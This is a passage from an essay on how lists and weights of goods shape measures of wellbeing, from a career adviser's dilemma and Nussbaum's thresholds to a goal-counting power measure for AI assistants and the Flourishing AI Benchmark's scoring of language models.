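In the last row, the artist's life scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.68, and the banker's scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 0.59. The adviser has reversed her recommendation without learning anything new about either life.

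Equal weights are not neutral, because the result depends on how she divides the list. Suppose she replaces relationships with five separate items for partner, parents, siblings, friends and neighbours, and the artist scores 0.8 and the banker 0.5 on each. With eight equally weighted items, the artist's life now leads, 0.65 to about 0.61.

The adviser could ask Paul to choose the weights, but his answer may change with his career. If he chose the last row of the table as an artist and the first as a banker, he would favour whichever life he was leading. She would again have to decide which Paul to follow, although both accept the same list and scores.

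Nussbaum avoids a weighted total because, as Levine summarises her view in *Introducing the Capabilities Approach*, human life has many dimensions and no single scale can measure them all. Nussbaum sets a threshold for each capability and holds that a society has failed its citizens if it neglects one capability to promote the others.

Setting thresholds takes the same kind of judgement as setting weights, and Ratti and Graves note that it is unclear where Nussbaum's thresholds lie. If the threshold for every good is 0.15, both of Paul's possible lives pass and the adviser can leave the choice to him. If it is 0.3, the artist's life fails because its income score is 0.2. If it is 0.55, both lives fail.

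Thresholds also give little guidance when a government can't bring everyone up to them. Suppose the minimum is 0.3 and a town can either raise ten people from 0.29 to 0.30 or raise one person from 0.05 to 0.25. An official who counts how many people reach the minimum will help the ten, but an official who gives priority to the worst off may help the one person. Liberal Currents reports that Claassen considers this choice too. The second official must still decide how much extra weight to give the worst off.

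An adviser can also do without weights, as London and Heidari do, by asking whether one life dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on every item and better on at least one. Suppose Paul could teach art, with scores of 0.6 for health, 0.8 for relationships, 0.5 for income and 0.5 for achievement. Teaching dominates his life as a struggling artist, so the adviser can recommend teaching over it whatever the weights. But neither teaching nor banking dominates the other, because banking pays better and teaching gives Paul better relationships.

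Longer lists make dominance rarer. If each of two lives is equally likely to be better on any given item, and the items are independent, the probability that one life dominates the other is 2^(1−n) for a list of n items, or one in eight for four items and one in 512 for ten. Real goods tend to go together (healthy people often earn more, for example), so dominance will be more common than this in practice.

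As a compromise, the adviser can use a range of weights and recommend a life only if it scores higher with every set she considers reasonable. If she thinks each of the four goods should count for at least 0.15, she recommends banking. If she lowers the minimum to 0.10, the weights in the last row of the table become reasonable and she can make no recommendation. The result depends on whether the minimum is above or below one seventh (about 0.14), and it is hard to imagine an argument precise enough to settle which it should be.

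The choice of weights matters less when one person is badly off in nearly every way. Wolff and de-Shalit emphasise that disadvantages tend to cluster, so a homeless man may also be ill, isolated and in danger. A government can often identify such people without agreeing on exact weights. Paul's adviser has a harder job because each of his lives is better in some important respect.

### Possible goals as a hidden list

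Measures that count possible goals don't require anyone to say which goals are good, but Heitzig and Potham still have to give their assistant a set of goals to count. They require every possible state of the world to belong to at least one goal (coverage). They also require a person's power to depend only on how many goals she can attain and how well, whatever the goals are (neutrality).

Coverage rules out very little. A designer could satisfy it with a single goal that contains every possible state. Everyone would always attain this goal, so everyone would have log₂ 1 = 0 bits of power whatever the assistant did.

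Under neutrality, how a designer divides goals has the same effect as weighting them. Suppose Nadia's robot has time to clear only one path, either to the kitchen, where she could make coffee, or to the front door, where she could meet a friend. If the designer lists coffee and company as one goal each, the robot has no reason to prefer either path. If the designer instead lists five kinds of coffee, clearing the path to the kitchen gives Nadia log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, while clearing the path to the door gives her none. The adviser who split relationships into five items changed her result in the same way.

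Heitzig and Potham criticise London and Heidari's approach partly because it is difficult to compile a list of fundamental capabilities. Their own approach has a similar difficulty, since someone must choose a set of goals. They partly acknowledge this, warning that the choice of goals and of how finely to describe the world could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate sets of goals. Such a set may also be harder to criticise than Nussbaum's list of ten items, because few people could inspect the millions of states in an AI system's model of the world.

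A designer could reduce the problem by giving the five kinds of coffee the combined weight of one goal. She would first have to judge that they are minor variations on the same thing and that meeting a friend is a separate goal.

### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

Some AI developers have turned a list of goods into a score. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 1,229 questions that measures how well language models support seven dimensions of a good life. The researchers took six of these from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, and added faith and spirituality.

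The scoring has four steps:

1. The model answers multiple-choice and other questions with known answers, many of them from exams in subjects such as anatomy and philosophy. This produces an objective score for each dimension.
2. It then writes advice on realistic situations. Other language models, playing experts in each dimension, grade the advice from 0 to 100.
3. The judges also grade advice on other dimensions when they think it is relevant. For example, the relationships judge may grade an answer about retirement savings that mentions talking to one's family.
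4. The geometric mean of these three scores gives the result for each dimension, and the geometric mean of the seven results gives the overall score.

Hilliard and colleagues combine the scores for seven dimensions using the geometric mean, which is the seventh root of their product. They chose it so that a high score in one dimension can't hide a low score in another. They set the threshold for strong alignment at 90, which they call "somewhat arbitrary". OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 28 models, but none reached 90 overall.

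| Dimension | o3 | Average of 28 models |
|---|---|---|
| Character and virtue | 87 | 58 |
| Close social relationships | 79 | 67 |
| Happiness and life satisfaction | 68 | 65 |
| Meaning and purpose | 66 | 56 |
| Mental and physical health | 83 | 72 |
| Financial and material stability | 88 | 81 |
| Faith and spirituality | 43 | 35 |
| **Overall** | **72** | **60** |

The choice of dimensions affects the score. VanderWeele looked for things that nearly everyone wants and that people value for their own sake. He treated religious community, like family, work and education, as a route to flourishing rather than a main component of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, had found that people active in a church tend to flourish more. This supports treating faith as a cause of flourishing, but doesn't by itself show that faith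 is part of it. Without the faith dimension, o3 would have scored about 78.

With a geometric mean, a 10% improvement in any of the seven dimensions has the same effect, but an extra point raises the overall score more in dimensions where a model scores low. Ten more points for faith would raise o3's overall score by about 2.2, while ten more for finance would raise it by about 1.1. A developer who wanted a better score would therefore have a strong reason to work on religious advice, even if most users were asking about money.

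Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The mix of questions mainly reflects what was available, and they have not addressed how well the dimensions apply across cultures. They tested each model once, and one of the judges was an OpenAI model, which may have favoured other OpenAI models. The models they tested have since been superseded.

The results also depend on how the test measures a good. For character, the 28 models averaged 32 on questions with known answers but 87 on the advice they wrote. The test scores only the models' answers, so it can't show whether people who follow their advice live better lives.

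The grading could also discourage a model from leaving decisions to the user. Hilliard and colleagues give the minimum score both to harmful advice and to answers that are useless because they defer or do not address the question. If Paul asked which career to choose and a model replied only that the decision was his, a judge might score that reply the same as harmful advice.
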